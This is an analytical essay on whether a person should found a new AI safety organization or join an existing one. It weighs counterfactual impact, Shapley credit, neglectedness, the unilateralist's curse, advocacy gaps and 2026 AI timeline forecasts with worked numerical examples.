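Hobbhahn's claim that the field loses very little when an organization fails depends on the staff having had no other way to contribute. The table tests this by varying only what each recruit in the example would have produced elsewhere.

| Each recruit's output elsewhere | Value if the organization struggles | Value if it succeeds | Expected value of founding |
|---|---|---|---|
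| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 |

Hobbhahn is right if the recruits had no other way into the field, because even a struggling organization is then worth 1.0 units, the same as joining, and the founder risks nothing by trying. If the recruits would otherwise have produced 0.6 units each, the field loses 1.4 units a year when the organization struggles, and founding is slightly harmful on average.

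Hobbhahn also expects that some rejected applicants would otherwise join teams that make AI more capable. If that work does harm, their output there is negative, and at −0.1 each, founding would be worth 2.6. One of his readers pointed out that some people live in countries with no AI safety organization and can't move. A founder who hires them locally doesn't take them from another safety organization.

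The estimate changes if the recruits come from MATS. Its figures suggest that a typical graduate has an 80% chance of a job in AI safety. If that is right and the graduate would produce 0.6 in that job, their expected output elsewhere is 0.48, and founding is worth only about 0.3.

However, the recruits are replaceable too. If the new organization hires someone who would have gone to METR, METR can hire another applicant. Suppose each recruit would have produced 0.6 elsewhere, but the people who take those jobs instead produce 0.4 and would otherwise have been idle. The field then loses only 0.2 per recruit, or 0.8 for all four, so founding adds 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. A surplus of applicants therefore supports Hobbhahn's argument even when the recruits have other offers. The argument is much weaker for senior recruits, because employers have trouble replacing them. If one recruit leaves a post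 where they would have produced 1.5, the post stays empty, and the other three would have been idle, founding adds only 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7.

A founder can check how much recruits would contribute elsewhere more easily than most of the other numbers, by asking each likely recruit which offers they have and what they would do if the organization didn't exist. The figure is probably low for someone who has been rejected everywhere for a year and high for someone who would leave a research post to join.

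How long a failure lasts also matters. In the example, joining is worth 3.0 over three years. Suppose the organization in the middle row of the table either succeeds or struggles from the start. Suppose also that if the founder closes it, the founder immediately takes a job worth 1.0 a year and the recruits go back to producing 0.3 each.

| When a struggling organization closes | Expected value of founding over three years |
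|---|---|
| After one year | 4.7 |
| After two years | 3.8 |
| Not within three years | 3.0 |

Founding and joining were equal when the comparison covered a single year, but over three years founding does better if the founder is willing to stop after a failed first year, because success brings benefits for all three years and failure brings losses for only one. This favors a trial with a fixed end date. It also means that the slow closures Gooen describes remove much of the advantage of taking a risk.

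### Whether the founder would have been a good manager

Hobbhahn's argument concerns the staff, but founding also takes the founder away from other useful work if, as one reader replied, most founders would also make good managers at existing organizations. In the example, joining is worth 2.0 if a senior post would otherwise stay empty. To match that in a single year, a founder with the same chance of success would have to recruit people who would each produce almost nothing elsewhere (at most 0.05).

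Experienced managers have a strong reason to look at existing vacancies before founding. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety non-profit that planned in mid-2026 to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 in a year. A manager who makes that growth possible affects many more people than a founder with four recruits.

Hobbhahn largely agrees about people who already have good positions, and tells them that staying is the right choice in nearly all circumstances. His exception is someone whose agenda could occupy many more people but whose employer can't put them in a position to develop it. In terms of the formula, the employer's limits keep this person's output low, and it would rise if they led their own team.

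The reader's reply also depends on an employer recognizing a good manager. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced professionals often get early, vague rejections from jobs that fit their backgrounds because they haven't shown enough knowledge of AI safety. Someone in this position should compare founding with the offers they can get. But a founder who lacks that knowledge will also have trouble persuading funders and may choose the wrong project.

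### Grants that have other uses

Founding uses money that could have gone to another project. Joining usually doesn't, because the employer would have paid the next-best hire anyway. If the new organization's grant would have produced 0.5 units elsewhere, the founder should subtract that, which lowers the value of founding in the example from 1.0 to 0.5.

A founder can easily count the cost of funding twice. If the funder would otherwise have paid for another organization to hire the same four people, the founder has already subtracted the work those people would have done there. A separate deduction for the funding is correct only if the money would have paid for something else, such as computing at another group.

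The source of the money therefore affects the estimate. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) repeats an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and this persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. If the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent its share on something half as valuable, the charity's counterfactual impact is $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000 = $1.2 million worth of nets. Similarly, a founder who persuades a donor from outside AI safety to fund the organization has to subtract only the value of what that donor would otherwise have funded, which may be small in terms of AI safety. A founder who takes money from a safety fund with other good applicants has to subtract more. If the fund has more money than it can assess proposals for, the founder mainly has to subtract the value of the grantmaker's time.

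80,000 Hours warns founders not to ignore what donors and staff would otherwise have done. A charity that appears to raise $100 for others has typically raised less, because donors would have given some of it anyway. Hiring people can also cost much more than their salaries if they would otherwise have done good, for example by donating from a well-paid job.

### Several people with a claim to the same result

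When a project needs several people, each of them can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them, so each can claim the whole result as their counterfactual impact.

Sempere illustrates this with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. A project that costs $2,000 produces 15 units of good. If both give, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, for a total of 30, although the project produced only 15.

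He prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each participant's value is the amount the total rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. If Alice joins first, she adds 0, because the project needs both of them, and Bob then adds 15. If Bob joins first, he adds 0 and Alice adds 15. Each has a Shapley value of (0 + 15) ÷ 2 = 7.5, and the two values add up to the real total of 15.

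Using Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact can change a decision. Suppose Alice and Bob could each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units instead of the joint project worth 15. If each looks only at counterfactual impact, the joint project seems better, because 15 is more than 10, and the world would get 15 units instead of 20. If they compare Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units of the joint project, so they choose the separate projects.

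Two potential co-founders can make the same mistake. Suppose each would produce 10 units at an existing organization, and together they would produce 15 at a new one. Each could wrongly treat the other as already committed and claim all 15 units, because the new organization would collapse without them. But if one refused, the other would produce 10 at an existing organization. The founding formula avoids this error by subtracting what the other person would have produced elsewhere. That leaves 15 − 10 = 5, which is less than the 10 the founder would have produced at an existing organization.

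If Bob has already paid his $1,000 and can't get it back, Alice would add 15 units by completing the joint project and 10 by choosing the alternative, so she should complete the joint project. One critic of Sempere argued that a simple use of Shapley values would lead her to the worse choice. Another commenter replied that a proper calculation would treat Bob's payment as fixed and give the same answer as the counterfactual method. A third thought that funders' decisions are rarely fixed in practice, since funders adjust to each other's choices year after year.

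Counterfactual impact works well for one person's decision if the estimate includes how other people would respond. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards. Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that without a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, ran in the winter of 2021, he would probably have found it hard to make the connections MATS needed to grow. Apollo Research came out of MATS. If MATS, Apollo's founders and its first funder were all necessary, each could claim all of Apollo's work, and a grantmaker who added up their reports would count Apollo three times. The Shapley method would give each of them a third of the credit.

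Sempere also applies the method to hiring. Suppose an organization creates a post worth 100 units, and three equally qualified applicants would otherwise be idle. No applicant has any counterfactual impact, because another would take the post. The organization's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33. In general, with *n* such applicants:

organization's share = n ÷ (n + 1)

The organization gets credit in every ordering except those where it arrives first, before anyone is available to do the job, which happens one time in *n* + 1. (Sempere gives a slightly different formula, which he calls unproven, and his figures of 85.71 and 2.38 for seven applicants are the correct ones for six.) He is still right that when many good applicants are idle, most of the credit for a filled post goes to whoever created it. This is the strongest theoretical support for Hobbhahn's call for more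 organizations, although existing organizations can create posts too.

Counterfactual credits can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so neither had any counterfactual impact, while the Shapley method gives each half the credit. Two groups planning nearly identical organizations are in a similar position. Knowing that they would share the credit equally would help them less than talking before either applies for money, so that one can join the other or choose a different project.

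### Rare successes and optimistic founders

Real outcomes may be much more unequal than the two in the example. The incubator Charity Entrepreneurship cites estimates that the best charities have 10 to 1,000 times the impact of an average one. But the incubator has an interest in encouraging founders, and the charities it names, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, don't work on AI.

Suppose the organization in the example also had a 1% chance of producing 100 units, taken from the 30% chance of ordinary success. Its expected output would rise from 2.2 to 3.15, and the value of founding from 1.0 to 1.95. If that chance were 0.1%, the value would be only about 1.1. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart before an organization exists, so a founder can't use an estimate to support a case that depends on such a result. The same caution applies to joining, since an exceptional employee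 can also have an exceptional effect, as in the case of the fundraiser and the new donor.

A new organization can also do serious harm. If the chance of struggling were 65% instead of 70%, and the other 5% were a chance of doing 10 units of harm, for example by speeding up AI development, the value of founding would fall from 1.0 to 0.45. Hobbhahn took this risk seriously but thought most new organizations had too little money to do that kind of damage. In 2023, he estimated that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the most advanced ones.

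People disagree about which founders to include in such an estimate. A commenter on Kidd's post suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd instead named organizations such as Redwood, METR and GovAI. Including the companies would make the range of outcomes far wider, and people who think they increased the danger from AI would count them as disasters.

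Founders usually estimate their own chance of success, and they have several reasons to set it too high. 80,000 Hours notes that estimates of a project's cost-effectiveness typically become more ordinary when done carefully, and that pilots usually perform better than the full programmes that follow. It also says that successful founders are typically obsessed with their idea and find it hard to imagine doing anything else. That obsession may help them persist after a failed grant application, but it makes them poor judges of whether to start.

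A founder can start from a rough success rate for similar organizations and adjust it only for specific reasons. Zurek's guesses about new AI safety organizations imply that perhaps 10% have real impact. At that rate, the example's expected output is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and founding is worth 0.2. A founder who estimates a 30% chance of success but gives the 10% figure equal weight would use 20%, which makes founding worth 0.6, still less than joining. Each additional 10 percentage points in the chance of success adds 0.4, as much as finding recruits who would each have produced 0.1 less elsewhere. Recruits' alternatives are easier to check than the chance of success, so a cautious founder can gain as much by choosing recruits carefully as by becoming more confident.

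Experience is one reason to raise the estimate. In a 2020 study of 2.7 million American founders, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that the average founder was 41.9 years old when starting a company, while founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% averaged 45. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to achieve very high growth. Business growth is a different goal from reducing risk, but 80,000 Hours expects the pattern to hold for projects that aim to do good. Young founders in AI safety should probably start with an estimate below the average success rate.

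### What founding does to a career

A year of founding also changes what the founder can do later. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours lists career capital and exploration value among the things to compare when choosing a job. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials and character people build in a job, and exploration value is what they learn about which work suits them.

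80,000 Hours thinks founding an organization can be one of the best ways to build career capital, because founders have to learn a great deal and the attempt impresses other people even if it fails. It expects that founders whose projects fail will probably have at least as much career capital as they would have gained otherwise, but it accepts that many people learn more in a structured job with a close mentor. These are its own judgments, and it offers no data on what happens to founders after their organizations close.

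In the example, a struggling year of founding is worth −0.2 units, compared with 1.0 for joining, a loss of 1.2 units. If that year made the person 10% more productive than a year in a job would have, and they went on to produce 2 units a year, the extra 0.2 a year would make up the loss in six years. A 20% advantage would make it up in three. If the job would have taught them just as much, the loss would be permanent. Shorter AI timelines make these gains less valuable, as Todd says of career capital in general.

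How much a founder loses by failing also depends on what they gave up. A senior researcher who leaves a good job may find that someone else has taken it. A recent graduate without an offer has no job to lose, and even after a failed project can show a future employer a hiring process, a budget or a published result. 80,000 Hours advises founders to have a backup plan, and suggests that savings make it easier to return to ordinary employment. Founders who succeed also give up other work, since getting a project off the ground probably takes 5 to 10 years.

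### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours recommends both founding organizations and helping existing ones grow, but its reviews of the two paths emphasize different shortages. Its founding review argues that there are many promising ideas for new organizations working on the most urgent problems, but comparatively few people who can carry them out. It adds that major donors would often give more if more projects met their standards. Its July 2026 review of scaling existing organizations argues that they have plans and money but can't find enough senior managers. The same person may be able to fill either gap.

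80,000 Hours' advice about founding is older and rests on less research. Todd (2023) published the founding review in September, and the version online in May 2026 still used Coefficient Giving's former name. 80,000 Hours describes the review as a medium-depth investigation and its scaling review as an in-depth one. Kidd complained in 2025 that the founding review "feels like a stub". In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed founding among its top paths, but outside its group of AI-focused careers, which includes grantmaking and field-building.

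The founding review qualifies its recommendation. It warns against deciding to become a founder and then looking for an idea, because this often produces one that sounds reasonable but isn't very good. Someone with a promising idea should test a small version, perhaps alongside a job, and design the test around the question that funders most need answered. A new evaluation group, for example, could show that it can find a dangerous behaviour in a publicly available model before it asks for a year's salaries.

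The review advises people without an idea to work on the problem first, ideally in a generalist role at a small, fast-growing organization that performs well. They would learn how to run such an organization and might notice gaps that outsiders miss, so joining also prepares them to found one.

The scaling review briefly addresses the choice between founding and joining. According to the review, people who understand AI safety and have helped an organization grow may also be suited to founding one, especially if they have built the internal systems of a fast-growing start-up or non-profit. It recommends that they talk to experts, read grantmakers' requests for proposals and consider where they have an advantage over other people. It gives no rule for comparing the two options and doesn't cover what a founder's recruits would otherwise do, so a reader who follows its advice would still need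 to ask the recruits.

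## What does neglectedness tell a prospective founder?

A founder also has to choose a problem to work on, and the usual advice is to look for a neglected one, meaning one that gets few people and little money for its size. The first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest and most valuable opportunities, so people who join later usually add less.

### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of an extra person into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort. Neglectedness is how much one more person adds to the effort in percentage terms. Scale and solvability together make up the problem's weight. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, then:

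gain = weight × ln(people after ÷ people before)

For one newcomer to a group of more than a few people, this is close to the weight divided by the number already there.

Suppose two problems matter equally and are equally hard, and progress on each grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. Five people who join a group of five add ln(10 ÷ 5), or about 0.69. Five who join a group of 100 add ln(105 ÷ 100), or about 0.05, so the first five add about 14 times as much. This is less than the 20-fold difference in headcount because the five newcomers to the small group also take opportunities from each other.

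The rule comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, connected it to the three factors. He began with a one-off problem, such as a scientific question, that people solve once their total effort reaches an unknown threshold. If nobody knows even roughly how high the threshold is, it is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 years of work as between 100 and 1,000. That gives:

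chance of success by the time people have spent z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here *x* is the least effort that could plausibly work and *y* is the most that could plausibly be needed. If *x* is 10 person-years and *y* is 10,000, every doubling of effort adds a 10% chance of success. The doubling from 10 to 20 takes 10 person-years, while the one from 5,000 to 10,000 takes 500 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields should follow a similar pattern if they contain many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with their value. Some evidence supports this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while spending on science grew exponentially, as a logarithmic rule predicts. American drug approvals show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that it may have other causes.

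He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. With square roots, five people who join five others add √10 − √5, or 0.93, while five who join a hundred add √105 − √100, or 0.25. The advantage falls from 14-fold to less than 4-fold. Wagner-Döbler counted leading contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress, but because AI safety is a young field, the 14-fold figure is probably optimistic.

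### Where the rule fails

The formula gives an infinite gain to the first person on an empty problem, which is absurd. In Cotton-Barratt's model, effort below some threshold achieves nothing. Raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have given almost no chance of success, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a large difference. Similarly, if a useful testing group needs eight people, five founders in an empty niche would produce nothing, but they would produce something by joining an existing group of five.

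80,000 Hours thinks returns normally diminish. It says very small efforts might have increasing returns, but it isn't sure, because an early attempt can show whether a problem deserves more work. It expects increasing returns more often within organizations than across problems, which is a reason for a founder to raise enough money for a full team. *Against neglectedness* says the rule of favoring neglected problems doesn't suit causes where the work does little good until every part is finished.

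According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, the problems people bother to analyse also differ in solvability, by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. A 14-fold advantage from neglectedness can easily disappear if the neglected problem is harder.

Counting the people already at work is harder than it looks, for three reasons:

- Cotton-Barratt's resources are everything people have spent so far. Five people who have worked on a topic for 20 years have spent as much as a hundred who started last year.
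- Outsiders may do most of the work without meaning to. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research.
- Any subject looks neglected if the founder defines it narrowly enough. Interpretability is crowded, but "interpretability of speech models in Portuguese" probably isn't.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that a crowded problem may have a promising approach that almost nobody is trying. A founder who finds a neglected approach still has to show that it is promising, since neglect alone doesn't show this.

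### Why a niche is empty

80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Its cautionary example is ageing, which many scientists avoid because they believe it is very hard to solve. A founder can check for four common reasons why others stay away.

| Why nobody is there | Test | What to do if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject is new | Find the event that created it, then ask funders and incubators who has proposed something since | Start soon, or join whoever is ahead |
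| The subject is unfashionable | Ask five specialists for their strongest objection | Go ahead if they mention only status, pay or publishing |
| Funders won't pay | Ask two funders whether they would back an excellent team | Look for a donor without the same restriction |
| Others examined it and rejected it | Find someone who tried or seriously considered it, and ask why they stopped | Go ahead only if something relevant has changed |

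The answers can overlap, since a subject may be unfashionable among researchers because funders avoid it. But it matters a great deal whether anyone has studied a neglected project and rejected it. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* includes a calculation that shows this. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each person who studies it judges correctly 75% of the time. A founder who judges it good, and knows of nobody else who has studied it, should think it has a 75% chance of being good. If one equally capable person studied it independently and rejected it, the chance falls to 50%. If two did, it falls to 25%.

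### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when several well-meaning people can each start a project alone. If the project is harmful, and each of *n* people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it good:

chance that someone starts it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty people it is 88%. Nobody has to be selfish or especially careless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. For example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done so earlier and hadn't.

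The curse matters most when one organization's mistake hurts everyone else, as when it publishes a dangerous method or turns a political party against AI regulation. A group that merely wastes its own grant does less damage. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position act alone less often, and offer three ways to decide when:

1. They can share their evidence and reasoning with the others who could start the project. This may not be possible if they can't identify each other or if the information is itself dangerous.
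2. They can lower their own estimate, on the assumption that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In the model, someone who is the only possible founder should act on any estimate above zero. With three other possible founders, the estimate should exceed zero by as much as a typical error of judgment.
3. They can defer to the group's decision while still believing it is wrong. The group might follow an existing law or custom or take a majority vote. Without a vote, each person can act only if they think a majority would agree.

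Voting works well if people's errors are independent. Suppose 15 people each judge a project correctly 75% of the time. If the project is bad, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them approves it, but less than a 2% chance that a majority does.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to start a project can be biased towards starting it, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the skills. A prospective founder should therefore also ask people who considered the subject and moved on. But no single adviser should be able to veto the plan. If ten advisers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a good project, there is a 65% chance that at least one will condemn it.

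Applying for a grant is a partial check on the founder's judgment, because a funder has to agree. The check is weaker when a founder can approach several funders and needs only one. If three funders each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 27%.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that their principle would have improved history, since much progress came from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most colleagues with access would probably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people with new ideas already face enough obstacles, such as lost funding, lost promotions and the difficulty of finding anything better. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead of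 discouraging independent action in general. This advice is reasonable for most research groups, whose failure does little harm to others. It is much less convincing for political campaigns, where the harm may be hard to foresee and other organizations share the blame.

### What people call neglected in 2026

Advocacy organizations that can lobby are the ones most often said to be neglected. American law strictly limits lobbying by 501(c)(3) charities, the usual form for a non-profit in the field. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* reports that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) devoted to AI safety spent $310,000.

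The smaller figure depends on which groups are counted. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a weak source, puts that 501(c)(4)'s lobbying at $2.1 million. The larger figure, for industry lobbying, shows how strong the opposition is, which makes the problem harder but not more neglected.

Political funding in support of AI safety is growing. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that two former members of Congress launched a pair of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) to support candidates who favor stronger regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that Anthropic supports, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Political advocacy for AI safety is therefore no longer an empty niche, though election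 spending doesn't replace lobbyists who meet officials every week.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priority. That is evidence that the work is important, but not that few people do it. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists existing groups that are looking for funding, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which suggests that advocacy is shorter of money than of organizations. An advocate should ask these groups about a job before starting a new one.

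Funders also have reason to be cautious about advocacy. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* accepts that failed research usually wastes only effort, while failed advocacy can make AI policy partisan or lead to a bad law that is hard to change. In the comments on *Shift resources to advocacy now*, one person blames lasting Republican opposition on advocates who worked with the Biden administration. Another thinks the opposition is weak and advocates can overcome it. A new advocacy group should decide where it stands on this question before it hires a lobbyist, because the unilateralist's curse is most likely to apply here.

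Advocacy abroad may be a clearer gap. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, written for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2025) claimed that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them. The examples include policy work in many neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave.

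AI security, which includes protecting models from theft, is on the same list. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a recent analysis in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Very few programmes train people for this work. These vacancies are a stronger reason to take one of the jobs, or to found a training programme, than to found a research group. Ordinary security firms may fill part of the gap, because companies will pay to protect their software. Zurek warns that models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could change what the field needs.

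The third claim concerns generalists, including field-builders, who organize courses and advise donors. At least three forum posts in mid-April 2026 described how hard it was to hire them. Zurek attributes this partly to a shortage of training programmes for generalists, and says that even most people who run university AI safety groups want to become researchers. Zurek also thinks there are almost no experienced field-builders outside AI safety. One reader found this astonishing, because tens of thousands of people organize for environmental, labour and health movements. If the reader is right, employers are partly looking in the wrong places, and a small organization that recruits and retrains such people could help many others. A generalist who wants to help directly will do more by joining an existing organization.

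### Whether founding is a neglected role

Founders and researchers depend on each other, so the number of people in each role shows little about which one the field lacks. If 30 organizations start in a year and 2,250 people finish fellowships, the logarithmic formula implies that one more founder is about 75 times as valuable as one more graduate. By the same reasoning, a hospital with one director and 2,000 nurses would need more directors.

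Applications to funders are better evidence. Zurek found no solid proof of a founder shortage, but lukeprog attributes the gaps to funders not receiving promising applications for most of the work they want done. This explanation comes from the funder best placed to know, but the post's opening claims don't include a count of applications, and "promising" depends on the funder's own standard. The explanation could also be true if there were plenty of founders who all proposed similar projects.

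Coefficient Giving has since closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, on 25 January 2026, so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. This change, together with the large start-up grants the foundation now offers, should attract more founders to the subjects it names, so a published list of gaps may be out of date within a year. A prospective founder should ask a grantmaker which of the listed gaps still has no good applicant, and which proposals for it the foundation has already turned down.

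## How do short AI timelines change the answer?

A timeline is a forecast of how long AI will take to reach a stated level, such as doing most research work itself. Someone who expects a short timeline expects to have few years for useful work, and founding an organization usually takes longer to prepare for than joining one.

### Break-even points

Set-up time is the period between the decision to found or join and the first useful work. If a person's yearly effect is steady after that:

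total effect = yearly effect × (time left − set-up time)

A new organization's total output is zero if time runs out during set-up. Time runs out, in this sense, when AI can do most research itself, because one more human team may matter much less after that.

Suppose founding is worth 1.5 units a year and joining 1.0, as in the earlier example if each recruit would have produced about 0.18 units elsewhere. Founding takes a year to set up and joining takes three months. With *T* years left, the two are equal when:

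1.5 × (T − 1) = 1.0 × (T − 0.25)

This gives T = 2.5 years, when each option has produced 2.25 units. With less time joining does better, and with more time founding does. If the founder needs only six months, the break-even point falls to one year. The general formula is:

break-even time = (F × f − J × j) ÷ (F − J)

Here *F* and *J* are the yearly effects of founding and joining, and *f* and *j* are their set-up times. In this example, each extra month of set-up for founding makes the break-even point three months later, and each extra month of set-up for joining makes it two months earlier.

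The result also depends on how much more a founder produces each year. A founder with a one-year set-up who then produces 1.2 units a year instead of 1.5 needs 4.75 years to catch up, and one who produces 1.0 never catches up.

### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows how much time is left, so a person has to weigh several possible dates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one year is left and a 50% chance that five years are. Founding produces nothing in the first case and 6 units in the second, for an average of 3.0. Joining produces 0.75 and 4.75, for an average of 2.75. If the chance of one year is 70%, founding averages 1.8 and joining 1.95. The averages are equal when that chance is 62.5%.

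A third plan is to take a job now and found an organization a year later if AI has not reached the stated level by then.

| Chance of one year | Chance of five years | Found now | Join and stay | Join, then found after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 4.2 | 3.55 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6 | 1.15 | 1.2 |

Waiting a year does better than founding now whenever the one-year case is more likely than not. The last column assumes that the person can tell after a year which case they are in, that founding still takes a full year, and that leaving does not hurt their employer. The real range of possible dates is wider than the table's cases, so waiting a year would settle less than it does in the table.

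Set-up time already spent no longer counts against founding. If a founder has just finished a year of set-up and learns that one year remains, continuing is worth 1.5 units and switching to a job is worth 0.75. For a founder who learns this halfway through the set-up year, both options are worth 0.75. Shorter forecasts are therefore a much better reason not to start an organization than to close one that already works.

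### How long set-up takes

Few founders publish their dates, and those who do measure different stages.

| Case | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute | First conversation with the funder to approval | 12 days |
| Resolution | First conversation with the funder to approval | 6 weeks |
| Ordinary applicants, in Gooen's estimate | Application to answer | 2 to 6 months |
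| Arcadia's alignment team | Start of building to eight staff and three projects | About 4 months |
| Formation Research | Start of work to solid progress | About 9 months of full-time work |

None of these covers the whole period from first idea to first publication, so a founder has to add the stages together. Two to six months of waiting for money plus the four months Arcadia took to build a team comes to 6 to 10 months. In the model, that delay puts the break-even point between one and two years. The total leaves out time spent forming the idea, and every case in the table except Gooen's estimate comes from people who got funding. Arcadia also had a host and an existing relationship with its funder.

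Founders may be able to hire quickly. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn describes many people as "lurking", meaning they would not start an organization but would soon join one if somebody else committed to leading it. He thinks the main difficulty is bringing these people together. A founder who has two or three of them ready to join before applying for funding can save much of the four months.

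Three months is a reasonable estimate of how long someone who already has an offer takes to become useful after joining. Hobbhahn used the ability to contribute within three months as one test of a good applicant. Someone without an offer also needs time to find a job, which Gooen puts at 2 to 6 months or more for people changing jobs. If the applicant takes six months in all to become useful, a founder who needs a year to set up catches up after two years instead of 2.5.

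### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, gives the most precise definitions. It also calls for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral party. It tracks three milestones:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
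- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The second is closest to the end of "time left" in the model.

These forecasts changed a lot during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved executive director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group changed its forecasts only slightly, and Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

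The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their several methods produced dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The table applies the model to some of these dates, for someone who decides in January 2027.

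| Forecast | Time left | Joining | Founding, one-year set-up | Founding, six-month set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher in February 2027 (the group's own model, fitted to the latest data) | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher in July 2027 (recent trend in AI's research judgment) | 6 months | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Researcher at the end of 2027 (recent trend in Anthropic's automation) | 1 year | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
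| Researcher in mid-2028 (trend in productivity that staff report) | 1.5 years | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Researcher at the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median in August) | 2 years | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Coder in January 2030 (60% likely by then, Halstead in August) | 3 years | 2.75 | 3.0 | 3.75 |

If the November forecasts are right, an organization that takes a year to set up will accomplish almost nothing before the milestone. A founder who sets up faster can accomplish as much as an employee or more only if the milestone arrives at the end of 2027 or later.

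Other people who follow the same evidence expect somewhat more time. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says it would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This could be modeled as a 45% chance that one arrives in mid-2027, 40% in mid-2028 and 15% in five years. Joining is then worth 1.3 units, compared with 1.2 for founding with a one-year set-up and 1.6 for founding with a six-month set-up, so the better choice depends on how quickly the founder can set up.

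Zvi adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline may leave, or if it has no fallback in case timelines are longer. That is a good argument for taking a job first, or for starting a team small enough to be useful within months.

### How far to trust the forecasts

The November forecasts depend heavily on one investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

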